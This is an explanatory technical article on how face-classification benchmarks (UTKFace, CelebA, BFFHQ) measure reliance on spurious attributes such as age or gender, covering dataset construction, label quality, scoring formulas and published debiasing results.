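# Measuring reliance on spurious attributes with bias-aligned and bias-conflicting accuracy on face benchmarks

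## What does it mean for a face classifier to rely on a spurious attribute?

A face classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that takes a photograph of a face and returns a label, such as male or female, young or old, smiling or not. Developers train the network on many labelled photographs, adjusting its weights until its outputs match the labels. The network can learn any visible pattern that improves the match, including patterns that hold only because of how the photographs were collected. If most of the smiling people in a collection are women, the network can learn to treat long hair and lipstick as evidence of a smile.

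In a spurious correlation, an attribute predicts the label on average but has no causal tie to it. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) counts gender and race among the spurious attributes that models can pick up, and describes the usual symptom as high average accuracy with very poor accuracy on some subgroups. The standard check on face classifiers therefore compares accuracy on test photographs that follow the pattern in the training data with accuracy on photographs that break it. What this comparison measures depends on what "relying on" an attribute means, and people use the phrase rather loosely.

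Suppose that somebody trains a gender classifier on photographs of mostly grown men and little girls. Hong and Yang (2021), in the appendix to *Unbiased Classification Through Bias-Contrastive and Bias-Balanced Learning*, describe a training set of exactly this kind, which they cut from the public face collection UTKFace. "Gender" here just means the male-or-female label that comes with each photograph. Two genders and two age brackets give four kinds of photograph:

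| | Adult | Young child |
|---|---|---|
| **Male** | Men: common in training, bias-aligned | Boys: rare in training, bias-conflicting |
| **Female** | Women: rare in training, bias-conflicting | Girls: common in training, bias-aligned |

Each cell is a *group*, meaning all the images that share one combination of gender and age. Gender is the *target*, the label the classifier should predict. Age is the *bias attribute* because it correlates with the target in the training data but does not define it. Photographs of men and girls are *bias-aligned* because they follow the training pattern, and photographs of women and boys are *bias-conflicting* because they break it. The *training correlation* is the share of training images that are bias-aligned, but studies compute this share differently, so one has to check how each one does it.

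A rule that labels all adults as male and all children as female uses only age, yet it is right about the men and the girls, who make up most of the training set. Hong and Yang explain the danger by splitting the content of an image into signal features, which explain the target, and bias features, which come from the bias attribute. A network can reach high accuracy on the bias features alone. *Ordinary training* (which papers label "ERM", for empirical risk minimisation, or "vanilla") minimises the average error over the training images with no correction for bias. It does nothing to discourage reliance on bias features, because the few women and boys barely affect the average.

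### Aligned and conflicting images

The terms "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting" come from *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020). An image is bias-aligned if a rule that looks only at the bias attribute, like the adult-means-male rule above, classifies it correctly, and bias-conflicting if the rule gets it wrong. Later papers word the definition differently. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) credits the earlier paper and calls an image aligned when it contains the attribute that usually accompanies its class, such as water behind a waterbird. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026), an image is aligned if it matches the dominant pairing in the training data. In a two-by-two case like the one above, all three definitions pick out the same photographs.

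"Bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting" describe an image relative to a training set, not a classifier's behaviour. A photograph of a forty-year-old woman is bias-conflicting for this training set but would be bias-aligned for one made up of women and boys. A given classifier may well label it correctly in either case.

Nam and colleagues also tracked accuracy during training on two artificial datasets. One contains handwritten digits, with each digit mostly shown in its own colour. The other contains small photographs of objects, with each kind of object mostly shown with its own type of image corruption. They describe learning curves in which ordinary training easily reached 100% accuracy on aligned images but only about 50% on conflicting ones. The 50% figure seems to be only a rough guide, since their tables show that when 99% of the training images were aligned, accuracy on conflicting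 images was 44.8% for the digits and 14.2% for the objects.

A comparison network, trained with a loss function designed to amplify the bias, did little better than random guessing on conflicting images. The ordinary network had therefore learned something about the target as well as the bias attribute. A network can rely on a spurious attribute to some degree while also using the right cue.

The error on aligned images quickly fell to almost zero. The error on conflicting images rose at first, presumably because the network was becoming more confident in the colour rule, and began to fall only once the aligned images were nearly solved. Nam and colleagues conclude that networks pick up a bias attribute, and do so early, when it is easier to learn than the target. When the bias attribute is harder to learn, its correlation with the target can be harmless. For example, a network trained to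 name the colour, with the digit as the bias attribute, scored 99.97% on a test set where the two were unrelated.

A skewed training set does not show that the resulting classifier relies on the skew. *UNMASK* (2026), which deals with text classifiers, looks for correlated attributes in the data and then tests separately which of them the model exploits, since it may exploit only some.

The pattern seen with coloured digits also appears with faces. In the 2020 experiments, a hair-colour classifier from ordinary training, with gender as the bias attribute, scored 70.3% on a balanced set of celebrity photographs and 52.5% on the conflicting ones. *BiasEdit* (2026) reports a similar gap for a smile classifier trained on images in which smiling is correlated with being female and young. With ordinary training, its accuracy was 96.6% on test images distributed like the training images and 46.9%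 in the worst group, slightly below chance.

Large pretrained networks have not solved the problem either. Mertia and colleagues trained a linear classifier to sort cars into urban and country types, using features from CLIP, a model pretrained on a huge number of captioned web images. The bias attributes were the background and a nearby object. The classifier scored 81.2% overall but 38.7% in the worst group.

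### Readable, used, and usable by a new head

A conflicting accuracy of 50% describes the classifier's output but doesn't show where in the network the problem arises. To locate it, we can divide the network into two parts. The *backbone*, which makes up most of the network, turns an image into a list of numbers called the image's *representation*. The *head*, the final and usually linear layer, turns the representation into a prediction. Because the head receives only the representation, it can use age only if the representation contains information about age in some form.

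There are then three things one might want to know about the gender classifier, and it is easy to take an answer to one of them for an answer to another:

- Can age be read from the representation?
- Does the present head use age when it predicts gender?
- If somebody kept the backbone and trained a new head on similarly skewed photographs, would the new head use age?

Researchers test whether age is readable from a representation by freezing the backbone and training a small new classifier, often a *linear probe*, to predict it. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) counts an attribute as encoded if this classifier does better than chance, and warns that the result depends on the evaluation data as well as the model. For example, suppose a representation records gender perfectly and contains nothing else. In a dataset where nine in ten males are adults and nine in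 ten females are children, guessing age from gender is right 90% of the time. In a balanced dataset, the same guess is right half the time. The same network therefore appears to encode age when tested on the first dataset but not on the second.

A face classifier uses an attribute if its head relies on that attribute to make predictions. Being able to read the attribute from the representation is only weak evidence of this, as the clearest examples, from medical imaging, show. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a model may encode a patient's race or sex, and that it remained unclear how to establish whether the model uses this information. More recently, *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* measured encoding and use separately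 for 24 patient attributes. Sex was the easiest to read, scoring 0.942 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it contributed essentially nothing to predicting what the X-ray showed. The study measured only linear use, and chest X-rays are not faces, but its results show that we cannot generally infer that a model uses an attribute because the attribute is easy to read.

If a representation contains no information about an attribute, however, a classifier built on it cannot rely on that attribute. *FLAC* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea by trying to make representations similar across the groups of a protected attribute, so that the information is removed altogether. Full removal would prevent use, but it isn't strictly necessary, since a classifier head may not use all the information available to it. A single failed linear probe also doesn't establish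 full removal, because another classifier might still recover the attribute.

People often reuse an existing backbone and train only a new head, so it matters in practice whether the *new* head would use the attribute. *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) reports an experiment that separates all three questions. The target was blond hair and the bias attribute was gender, with blond men rare in training. One of the classifiers was trained with GroupDRO, which uses group labels to reduce the error in whichever group has the highest error.

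With its own head, this classifier reached 86.3% accuracy in the worst group. Deng and colleagues then froze the backbone and trained a new head on the original, skewed photographs. Worst-group accuracy dropped to 40.7%, almost the same as the 40.0% they got from the backbone of an ordinarily trained network. But new heads trained on group-balanced photographs reached roughly 79 to 84% across the backbones, so the backbones already contained the information needed to recognise blond hair. A probe for gender was right 92.5% of the time.

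Deng and colleagues say that neither the 40.7% nor the 92.5% shows that the GroupDRO classifier's original head uses gender. The fresh head's score also depends on how one optimises that head and how strongly the representation encodes hair colour, so the drop in its score is not purely an effect of gender.

They also trained a version with an extra penalty that pulls the average representations of men and women together within each hair colour. The original head's worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.3% to 88.0%, while the fresh head's rose from 40.7% to 64.1% and the gender probe's accuracy fell to 72.2%. Two classifiers with similar scores on the standard test can therefore give very different results when someone reuses their backbones. Accuracy on aligned and conflicting faces is evidence about the head that made the predictions, but it doesn't establish how much gender information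 the backbone encodes or how well a new head trained on it would perform.

### Reliance and unequal accuracy

A classifier can also work worse for some people than for others without using any spurious cue. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes several ways a training set can be unbalanced. In a spurious correlation, an attribute goes with a particular label during training but not at test time, and its presence makes the model too confident in that label. In an attribute imbalance, some value of the attribute is scarce, and the model becomes less confident on images that have it. In a class imbalance, a label is scarce. Real datasets often have more than one of these problems.

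For gender and age, the difference is in the direction of the errors. If the training set has few children but as many boys as girls, a gender classifier might do badly on children, but there is no reason to expect its errors to favor either gender, because being a child does not predict gender in the training data. If the training set instead consists of men and girls, a classifier that relies on age would label boys as female and women as male.

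Scarce data and spurious correlations also call for different remedies. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that a performance gap between race-annotated groups in FairFace, another face collection, shrank substantially with 1.6 times as much data for the black-annotated group. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) reports a similar effect. A gender classifier trained on UTKFace recognised 83.0% of White women as female but only 55.0% of Black women. With a demographically balanced training set, the figure rose to 72.1% for Black women and fell to 78.5% for White women. Adding data from the group the classifier does worse on is a sensible response to scarcity. In the men-and-girls case it could easily backfire, because the correlation gets stronger if the extra children are mostly girls. That training set needs boys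 and women in particular.

Unequal accuracy may still be a sign of reliance, but error rates alone can't establish that. The UTKFace classifier in the 2025 audit classified 92.5% of Black men correctly, so its mistakes on Black faces were mostly women labelled "male". It may have used skin colour as a cue for gender, or something else that varies with race in the photographs, such as hair length.

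Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) noted in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* that, in a well-known set of parliamentarians' portraits, very few men have long hair and almost no light-skinned women have short hair, so a comparison by skin colour is partly a comparison by hair length. They generated artificial faces that varied in chosen attributes while keeping the others as constant as possible, and had people annotate the faces to catch unintended changes. Their experiment found effects of gender, hair length, age and facial hair, whereas the conventional comparison had reported biases by gender and skin colour.

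Reliance can be defined by a question also used to assess fairness: would changing the attribute, all else being equal, systematically change the output? For a gender classifier, that means making the same face older or younger and seeing whether the predicted gender flips. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) applies this kind of test to photographs from two existing face collections, altering the features that people associate with a person's sex and checking that the edits preserve other attributes. As the title implies, one has to check separately whether a classifier that passes such a test also treats groups equally.

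## How are the face benchmarks built, and what do their labels record?

Hong and Yang took their images of men and girls from UTKFace, a collection of more than 20,000 photographs of faces aged 0 to 116. AICIP, the research group that distributes the collection, records the labels in the file names as an age in years, a 0 for male or a 1 for female, and a digit from 0 to 4 for White, Black, Asian, Indian or "Others". Hong and Yang created the link between age and gender themselves, by leaving photographs out. Often, one team collects and labels faces for its own purposes, and another team later builds a benchmark from a subset in which two of the labels are correlated.

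In *Age Progression/Regression by Conditional Adversarial Autoencoder*, Zhang, Song and Qi (2017) originally built UTKFace to make photographed faces look older or younger. They needed faces of every age, but existing collections had few babies or very old people. They took about 3,000 images from two of those collections, Morph and CACD, and downloaded another 7,670 from Bing and Google with search terms such as "baby", "boy" and "15 years old". For the downloaded faces, they took age and gender from the image caption or a program that estimates age. The resulting 10,670 faces had an even spread of ages and genders.

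The public release is about twice that size, so this account can't cover all of it, and AICIP describes the labelling differently. According to AICIP, a program called DEX estimated age, gender and race, and a human annotator double-checked the results. DEX comes from ETH Zurich and is based on its *IMDB-WIKI* dataset, which consists of photographs of popular actors with the date of birth and gender from their online profiles. ETH Zurich offers pretrained models for age and gender but doesn't describe any race labels, so it is hard to see how DEX could have estimated race. The annotator may have assigned most of the race labels alone.

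Published counts of the collection also differ slightly. *Reducing Racial Bias in Facial Age Prediction using Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) lists 23,705 images, including 10,078 labelled White and 1,692 labelled "Others". *Towards Reducing Bias in Gender Classification* (2019) gives 23,070 and mentions a few wrong labels that were corrected by hand. *DBFed* (2023) leaves out the "Others" category on the grounds that it is too small and not properly labelled.

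### The men-and-girls split, step by step

Hong and Yang made two training sets from UTKFace, one with age as the bias attribute and one with race. The age version goes like this:

1. Gender is the target, with the male and female labels as AICIP supplies them.
2. Everyone aged 20 or over goes into one age bracket and everyone aged 10 or under into the other. The 11- to 19-year-olds drop out.
3. Hong and Yang then discard photographs until the men far outnumber the boys and the girls far outnumber the women.

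For the race version, they replace step 2 with a division into White and non-white, and nobody drops out at that stage. These are the training images that remain:

| | Aged 20 or over | Aged 10 or under | White | Non-white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Male** | 8,229 | 822 | 4,354 | 435 |
| **Female** | 134 | 1,346 | 534 | 5,344 |

In the main text, Hong and Yang state that they forced the correlation to be p(y|b) = 0.9, where y is the target and b the bias attribute. Read literally, this means that 90% of the adults are male and 90% of the children are female. The counts for the age version show something else:

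| | Age version | Race version |
|---|---|---|
| Males who are adult / White | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Females who are children / non-white | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Adults / White people who are male | 98.4% | 89.1% |
| Children / non-white people who are female | 62.1% | 92.5% |
| Male share of the whole training set | 85.9% | 44.9% |

The first two rows show how the sets were built. Within each gender, the smaller age group is one tenth the size of the larger, rounded down, with 822 boys to 8,229 men and 134 women to 1,346 girls. About 10 in 11 males are therefore adults, a share of 0.909. Hong and Yang fixed the share of each age bracket within a gender, p(b|y), not the share of each gender within an age bracket.

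The two quantities are close when the two aligned groups are about the same size. The groups are roughly equal for race, so the stated 0.9 is a fair description there. The age version has six times as many men as girls, so the two quantities differ. With the same numbers of men and girls, a set with p(y|b) = 0.9 would contain about 914 women and 150 boys, but the actual set has nearly the reverse, with 134 women and 822 boys.

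This looks like a slip in the description, and it need not have harmed the training. One of Hong and Yang's methods uses p(y|b), but calculates it from the training labels. The slip matters to anyone who wants to rebuild the dataset from the text or compare it with another dataset "at 0.9". Over all the training images, the correlation is 90.9% in both versions.

The surplus of males also affects what a network can learn from age. Males make up 86% of the age version, so the odds that a photograph shows a male are about 6 to 1. Learning that the person is an adult multiplies these odds by ten, to 61 to 1. Learning that the person is a child divides them by ten, to about 0.6 to 1, which is only a mild lean towards female. Age is equally strong evidence in both directions, but because of the surplus of males, it predicts gender much more reliably for adults than for children.

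So the age version has a class imbalance as well as a spurious correlation. A network that always answers "male" is right 86% of the time. For women, the age cue and the surplus of males both favour the wrong answer, while for boys the age cue favours the wrong answer and the surplus favours the right one. Hong and Yang report that their ordinarily trained network got 46.5% of the conflicting faces right, but that figure combines women and boys, and there is little reason to expect the network to do equally badly on both.

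The shortage of women comes entirely from the removals. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) also uses UTKFace, with age as the target and gender as the sensitive attribute. It divides people at 35 instead of leaving a gap between age brackets, and draws 2,477 images from each combination of gender and age bracket for a balanced subset. UTKFace must contain well over two thousand women above 35, but Hong and Yang kept only 134 women of all adult ages.

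It is less clear how Hong and Yang chose the test faces. They mention a validation set and give the training counts, but not the number of test images in each group. The instructions published with their code list the commands for the race and age tasks but don't describe the test split, so the test counts have to come from the data-loading code.

### Why the blond-hair task needed cutting down

CelebA is much larger than UTKFace, and its labels are all yes-or-no. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) reports that it has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, mostly celebrities, each labelled for 40 attributes such as "Male", "Young", "Blond Hair" and "Heavy Makeup". Unlike UTKFace, CelebA already contains strong correlations between some of these attributes and gender, so removing anything may seem unnecessary.

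Heavy makeup is correlated with gender in Hong and Yang's training set, where gender is the bias attribute. The set has 49,804 images of women with heavy makeup and 25,789 of women without it, compared with 163 images of men with heavy makeup and 54,460 of men without it. Predicting makeup for every woman and no makeup for every man would be correct for 80% of these images.

Blond hair is different, and Hong and Yang noticed that women outnumber men among the blond people and also among everybody else. Their published counts allow a rough reconstruction of the problem. The makeup task uses 130,216 images, which is exactly four fifths of CelebA's 162,770 training images, so they presumably held back the rest for validation. If the blond-hair task started from a pool of the same size, the pool looked like this:

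| | Blond | Not blond | Not blond, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 18,279 | about 57,300 | 1,558 |
| **Men** | 1,098 | 53,577 | 53,577 |

In the full pool, about three quarters of the women and 98% of the men are not blond. The most accurate way to guess hair colour from gender alone is therefore to answer "not blond" every time, which makes no use of gender. Nam and colleagues' definition of bias-aligned gives an odd result here, because it would make all blond people bias-conflicting, women as well as men.

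Hong and Yang fixed this by discarding nearly all of the non-blond women, which removed about 43% of the photographs. In what remains, 92% of the women are blond and 98% of the men are not, so predicting hair color from gender alone is right 96% of the time. The correlation between gender and hair color is now largely a result of this selection.

I don't think the truncation was strictly necessary for the test to work.

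Even in the full pool, women are about twelve times as likely as men to be blond, so a network can use a female face as evidence, but not proof, of blond hair. Deng and colleagues' experiment with fresh heads used a version in which blond men were the rare group. In Hong and Yang's version, non-blond women are also rare. Both versions are called CelebA blond hair, but their scores are not comparable.

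### BFFHQ

In BFFHQ ("biased FFHQ"), age is the target and gender is the bias attribute, the reverse of Hong and Yang's age task. Kim, Lee and Choo (2021), in *BiaSwap*, built it from Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection of 70,000 high-resolution portraits. They defined "young" as ages 10 to 29 and "old" as 40 to 59, and chose 19,200 training images in which 99% of the faces are young women or old men. The other 1%, about 192 images, show young men or old women. For evaluation, they set aside 2,000 images with age and gender evenly mixed.

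"Young" means something different in BFFHQ than in the UTKFace split. Hong and Yang's young group stops at age 10, where BFFHQ's begins. Their classifier could use the difference between a child's face and an adult's, whereas a BFFHQ classifier has to tell a 25-year-old from a 45-year-old.

BFFHQ also has several versions. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (2021) keeps the 19,200 training images, but only 96 of them (0.5%) are conflicting. Its 1,000 test images are all conflicting, because a biased classifier can inflate its score on a balanced test set by getting the aligned half right. Lee and colleagues later used versions with between 0.5% and 20% conflicting images and went back to a balanced test set. In *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), a study of image generators, 95% of the young faces are female and 95% of the old faces are male. These percentages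 are the share of each gender within an age class, so they are again p(b|y), this time correctly described. *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient* (2022) even lists gender as the target and age as the bias attribute. Interpreting a BFFHQ score therefore requires knowing the percentage of conflicting images, the target and the type of test set.

The source of BFFHQ's age and gender labels is unclear. Kim and colleagues list age and gender among the attributes of each face, along with head pose, glasses and emotion, but don't explain who or what assigned the labels. A separate project, *FFHQ Aging Dataset*, collected age and gender labels for the same portraits through Appen, a crowdsourcing platform. Neither of the two 2021 BFFHQ papers cites that project.

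### How often the labels are wrong

CelebA is the only one of the three collections with a thorough published audit among the sources discussed here.

A professional labelling company assigned CelebA's attribute labels, and the only description of the process is one sentence saying so. To check the labels, Wu and colleagues had two people independently label 1,000 random images, to see how often people agree on the attributes. They also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate photographs in CelebA and counted how often the two copies had contradictory labels. For the attributes on which people agreed at least 95% of the time, they compared CelebA's labels with a consensus of two annotators.

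| Attribute | Disagreements between two annotators, per 1,000 images | Contradictions in 5,068 duplicate pairs | Contradictions relative to random labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 23 | 12 | 0.005 |
| Blond Hair | 101 | 112 | 0.083 |
| Smiling | 141 | 196 | 0.077 |
| Young | 169 | 190 | 0.097 |
| Heavy Makeup | 181 | 249 | 0.103 |

The last column divides the number of contradictions by the number expected if the labels were assigned at random with the same overall frequencies. By this measure, the gender labels are very consistent. The labels for hair colour, youth and makeup, the attributes that benchmarks use as targets, are considerably less consistent.

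Labels can be wrong even for attributes that annotators agree on. Wu and colleagues' annotators rarely disagreed about who was bald, yet they rejected 43% of the "bald" labels in CelebA. Unclear definitions may explain some of the rejections. For attributes such as necklaces, the company that labeled CelebA may also have seen the full photograph, while Wu and colleagues' annotators saw only a cropped face. For "Male", the annotators rejected 4.2% of the positive labels and 0.18% of the negative ones.

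A 4.2% error rate can have a large effect on small groups. If 4.2% of the roughly 54,600 training images labelled male are mislabelled, about 2,300 of them show women. That is twice the number of images labelled as blond men and fourteen times the number labelled as men with heavy makeup, so even a small fraction of these women could make up much of either group. A classifier that correctly recognised makeup on women mislabelled as men would then appear to have overcome a gender bias.

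However, about two thirds of the women in the makeup task wear heavy makeup, so spreading the errors evenly would put about 1,500 mislabelled women into a group of only 163. Either most of the mislabelled women don't wear heavy makeup, or the 4.2% estimate, which is based on 21 of 500 faces, is too high. The audit doesn't show how many of the 163 are really men, so somebody would have to look at them to find out.

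Hong and Yang's 134 women are less exposed to this problem, even though the group is smaller. Blond men are rare in CelebA, so mislabelled images from a much larger group can outnumber them. Adult women are common in UTKFace, and if Hong and Yang removed them at random, the 134 who remain should have about the same rate of label errors as all the adult women in UTKFace. But nobody seems to have measured that rate with anything like the care of the CelebA audit.

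### Apparent age and observed gender

The age in a UTKFace file name is mostly a judgement of how old the person looks, estimated by a program and checked by an annotator. By contrast, ChaLearn's *Dataset description* covers APPA-REAL, a set of 7,591 faces that records both each person's real age and the average of about 38 guesses by viewers. That many guesses gives the average apparent age a standard error of only 0.3.

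For a test of spurious cues, apparent age may be a better choice than true age. A network receives only the photograph, so if a 45-year-old looks 30, it is unlikely to respond to the other 15 years. The position of a benchmark's age boundaries matters more. In Hong and Yang's split, a label has to be wrong by about ten years or more to move a child into the adult bracket. In the version of UTKFace that divides people at 35, an error of one year can put someone in the wrong group. CelebA's "Young" label has no published cut-off, which may be why two annotators disagreed on one face in six.

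Gender labels for small children are a bigger worry. Hong and Yang's young bracket includes newborns, and they shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels. At that size a baby boy and a baby girl can look much the same, and the original label may have come from a caption, a search term or a program whose data consisted of actors. A classifier may therefore do badly on boys because the task is nearly impossible or the labels are unreliable, rather than because it uses age. Comparing boys with girls helps a little, since a network that can't tell them apart should do badly on both.

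More basically, critics object that all three benchmarks use only two genders, which leaves out anyone who is neither male nor female. In UTKFace and CelebA, the labels also come from observers or programs rather than the people photographed. If a trans woman's photograph is labelled "male", a classifier that calls her female is marked wrong. OpenAI acknowledged such problems in a passage about the FairFace collection, quoted by the blogger jack in *FairFace*. It cited Bowker and Star (2000) and Keyes (2018) on the inherent problems of race and gender classification and added that FairFace leaves out entire large demographic groups, but it still used FairFace's two genders and seven races.

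The defence of using these labels is that they serve only as a test bed. The colour of a digit doesn't matter in itself, but coloured-digit experiments still show whether a training method resists a shortcut. On this view, "gender" in UTKFace is just a visible property that observers mostly agree on, and the benchmark measures whether a network learns that property or uses age instead.

This is a reasonable defence when somebody compares two training methods on the same photographs, but a much weaker one when they make claims about how a classifier treats actual women. It also holds only if the labelling errors are unrelated to the bias attribute. Suppose DEX tended to label older women with short hair as male, and the annotator left some of these labels uncorrected. The benchmark's labels would then reflect the shortcut, and a classifier that made the same mistake would be scored as correct.

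## How are the scores computed, and what do published results look like?

A test of the men-and-girls classifier produces four accuracies, one for each group. Let M be the percentage of men that the classifier labels correctly, and let G, B and W be the percentages for girls, boys and women. Almost every score in this literature combines these four numbers in some way:

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
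| Aligned accuracy (A) | (M + G) / 2 |
| Conflicting accuracy (C) | (B + W) / 2 |
| Unbiased accuracy (U) | (M + G + B + W) / 4, which equals (A + C) / 2 |
| Alignment gap | A − C |
| Worst-group accuracy | the smallest of M, G, B and W |
| Equalized odds difference | (abs(G − W) + abs(M − B)) / 2 |

The last score comes from the fairness literature, and lower is better. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Marginal Debiased Network for Fair Visual Recognition*, describe equalized odds as parity of true positive and false positive rates between the values of the bias attribute. If "female" is the positive answer, the true positive rate is W for adults and G for children, while the false positive rates are 100 − M and 100 − B. Averaging the two differences gives the formula above, and their published figures fit it. A version that took the larger difference, or the sum, would give other numbers.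 (Lee and colleagues' Align-Conflict score is a further way of combining accuracies, and matters mainly for tuning.)

Some useless classifiers show what each score can miss:

| Rule | Aligned | Conflicting | Unbiased | Gap | Worst group | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults are male, children female | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Adults are female, children male | 0 | 100 | 50 | −100 | 0 | 100 |
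| Everybody is female | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second rule gets perfect conflicting accuracy using only age. The third has no gap and perfect equalized odds because it performs equally badly for both age brackets. Only the unbiased and worst-group accuracies show that all three rules are flawed.

When Wang and colleagues trained a network directly to equalise its loss between aligned and conflicting images, it collapsed to exactly the third rule's scores. They suggest it had found a shortcut of this kind, such as getting every woman and girl right and every man and boy wrong.

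### Building the unbiased score

Unbiased accuracy gives each of the four groups a weight of one quarter, however many test photographs the group has. One way to compute it is to keep all the test images and average the four groups' accuracies. *Learning Bias-Invariant Representation by Cross-Sample Mutual Information Minimization* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) does this for CelebA. It uses all 19,867 photographs in the official validation set and weights the accuracies by combination of target and bias attribute, following Nam and colleagues.

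The alternative to averaging accuracy over groups is to discard images until the groups are equally large, then report plain accuracy on the rest. If the discards are random, the expected score is the same. Averaging keeps more images, but a balanced test set is harder to misuse because ordinary accuracy on it already weights the groups equally.

A problem arises when "balanced" doesn't require groups of equal size. In the FLAC paper, Sarridis and colleagues evaluate on test sets provided by Hong and Yang, and describe the unbiased ones as balanced between aligned and conflicting images. This makes the two halves equal in size, but the groups within each half can still differ in size.

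Suppose a test set has 1,000 men, 400 girls, 400 boys and 1,000 women, and a classifier gets 98%, 96%, 70% and 30% of them right, respectively. Half of the images are bias-aligned and half are bias-conflicting. Averaging over the four groups gives 73.5%, but plain accuracy is 69.4%, because it gives the women more weight than the boys. This gap of about four points is larger than the difference between many of the methods below.

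Conflicting accuracy raises the same issue of whether to pool images or average groups. For the blond-hair task, Zhu and colleagues count both blond men and non-blond women as conflicting, and CelebA's training set has about fifty times as many images of non-blond women as of blond men. Their baseline scores 52.5% on conflicting images. If they had pooled the images, that score would mean the network mistook roughly half of all non-blond women for blondes, which is hard to believe. They presumably averaged the two groups' accuracies, so errors on blond men could pull the score down.

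All of these choices matter less than the decision to reweight. With age as the bias attribute, Hong and Yang's ordinarily trained network scores only 46.5% on conflicting faces. On a test set with the same 90.9% share of aligned faces as the training set, it would still score about 93% overall, so the failure on conflicting faces could easily go unnoticed.

### Hong and Yang's results on UTKFace

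Hong and Yang report unbiased accuracy (U) and bias-conflicting accuracy (C) but not bias-aligned accuracy (A). Since U is the average of A and C, A = 2U − C. For ordinary training with age as the bias attribute, this gives 2 × 72.3 − 46.5 = 98.1. The calculation assumes that aligned and conflicting faces have equal weight in U, and that boys and women have the same relative weight in U and C. The FLAC paper's description of the test sets supports the first assumption. Rounding can change the result by up to 0.15 points.

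Besides ordinary training, the comparison covers five methods and one combination. All of them use the bias labels during training but not at test time:

- LNL ("Learning Not to Learn") adds a branch that tries to predict the bias attribute from the representation, and trains the backbone to make that branch fail.
- Domain-independent training gives each value of the bias attribute its own head, so adults and children have separate gender classifiers on a shared backbone. At test time it combines the outputs of the heads.
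- EnD adds two terms to the loss. As Barbano, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022), in *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations*, explain, one makes images with the same bias attribute less similar in the representation, and the other makes images with the same target but different bias attributes more similar.
- BiasCon also pulls together images that share a target but not a bias attribute, but it uses a contrastive loss, which compares the similarity of each such pair with that of all the other pairs in the batch.
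- BiasBal gives the network the training correlation for free, by adding the logarithm of p(y|b) to its output scores during training and leaving it out at test time.

Among the adults in the training set, males outnumber females by 61 to 1. For each training image of an adult, BiasBal therefore raises the "male" logit by log 61, or about 4.1, relative to the "female" logit. The network then gains nothing by learning that adults are usually male, so it does better to learn other differences between men and women. The adjustment is removed at test time, so the network's output should suit a population in which each age bracket is half male and half female.

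Hong and Yang used a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, which had already learned to classify the everyday objects in the ImageNet collection. They trained each method three times with different random seeds. For every run, they took the test score from the epoch (pass through the training data) with the highest unbiased accuracy on a validation set. These are the averages, with aligned accuracy recovered as above:

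| Method | Age: unbiased | Age: conflicting | Age: aligned | Race: unbiased | Race: conflicting | Race: aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3 | 46.5 | 98.1 | 87.4 | 79.1 | 95.7 |
| LNL | 72.9 | 47.0 | 98.8 | 87.3 | 78.8 | 95.8 |
| Domain-independent | 75.6 | 60.0 | 91.2 | 88.9 | 89.1 | 88.7 |
| EnD | 73.2 | 47.9 | 98.5 | 88.4 | 81.6 | 95.2 |
| BiasCon | 75.7 | 61.7 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 88.8 | 91.8 |
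| BiasBal | 78.8 | 76.7 | 80.9 | 90.4 | 89.9 | 90.9 |
| BiasCon + BiasBal | 79.1 | 71.7 | 86.5 | 91.0 | 89.2 | 92.8 |

Ordinary training leaves an alignment gap of 51.6 points for age but 16.6 for race, even though 90.9% of the training images are aligned in both cases. The overall training correlation therefore does not reliably predict the size of the gap.

LNL and EnD hardly help with age. Hong and Yang explain that when the correlation is strong, most images that share a bias attribute also share a target, so EnD pushes apart images with the same target. The methods that do raise conflicting accuracy on age all lose aligned accuracy. BiasBal gains 30.2 points on conflicting faces and loses 17.2 on aligned ones, which still leaves it well ahead on the unbiased score. The total can rise while aligned accuracy falls, as it does here, so Hong and Yang are too generous when they say that BiasCon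 and BiasBal do not hurt performance on aligned images because the total goes up.

The best method depends on the column. For age, the combination has the highest unbiased accuracy, BiasBal on its own has the highest conflicting accuracy and the smallest gap, and LNL has the highest aligned accuracy. For race, the combination again has the highest unbiased accuracy and BiasBal the highest conflicting accuracy, but domain-independent training has the smallest absolute gap.

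I wouldn't put much weight on the difference between BiasBal and the combination. On age, their unbiased scores differ by 0.3 points, with standard errors of 0.4 and 0.3. Their conflicting scores differ by 5.0 points, but BiasBal's score has a standard error of 3.2 and each method was run only three times, so even that gap could easily be due to chance.

BiasBal's standard errors show that its conflicting accuracy varied a lot from run to run while its unbiased accuracy barely changed, so its aligned accuracy must have moved in the opposite direction to its conflicting accuracy. Changing the random seed seems to have shifted correct answers between the aligned and conflicting halves of the test set without making the network much better or worse at recognising gender overall. One method could therefore beat another by several points of conflicting accuracy just by trading away aligned accuracy.

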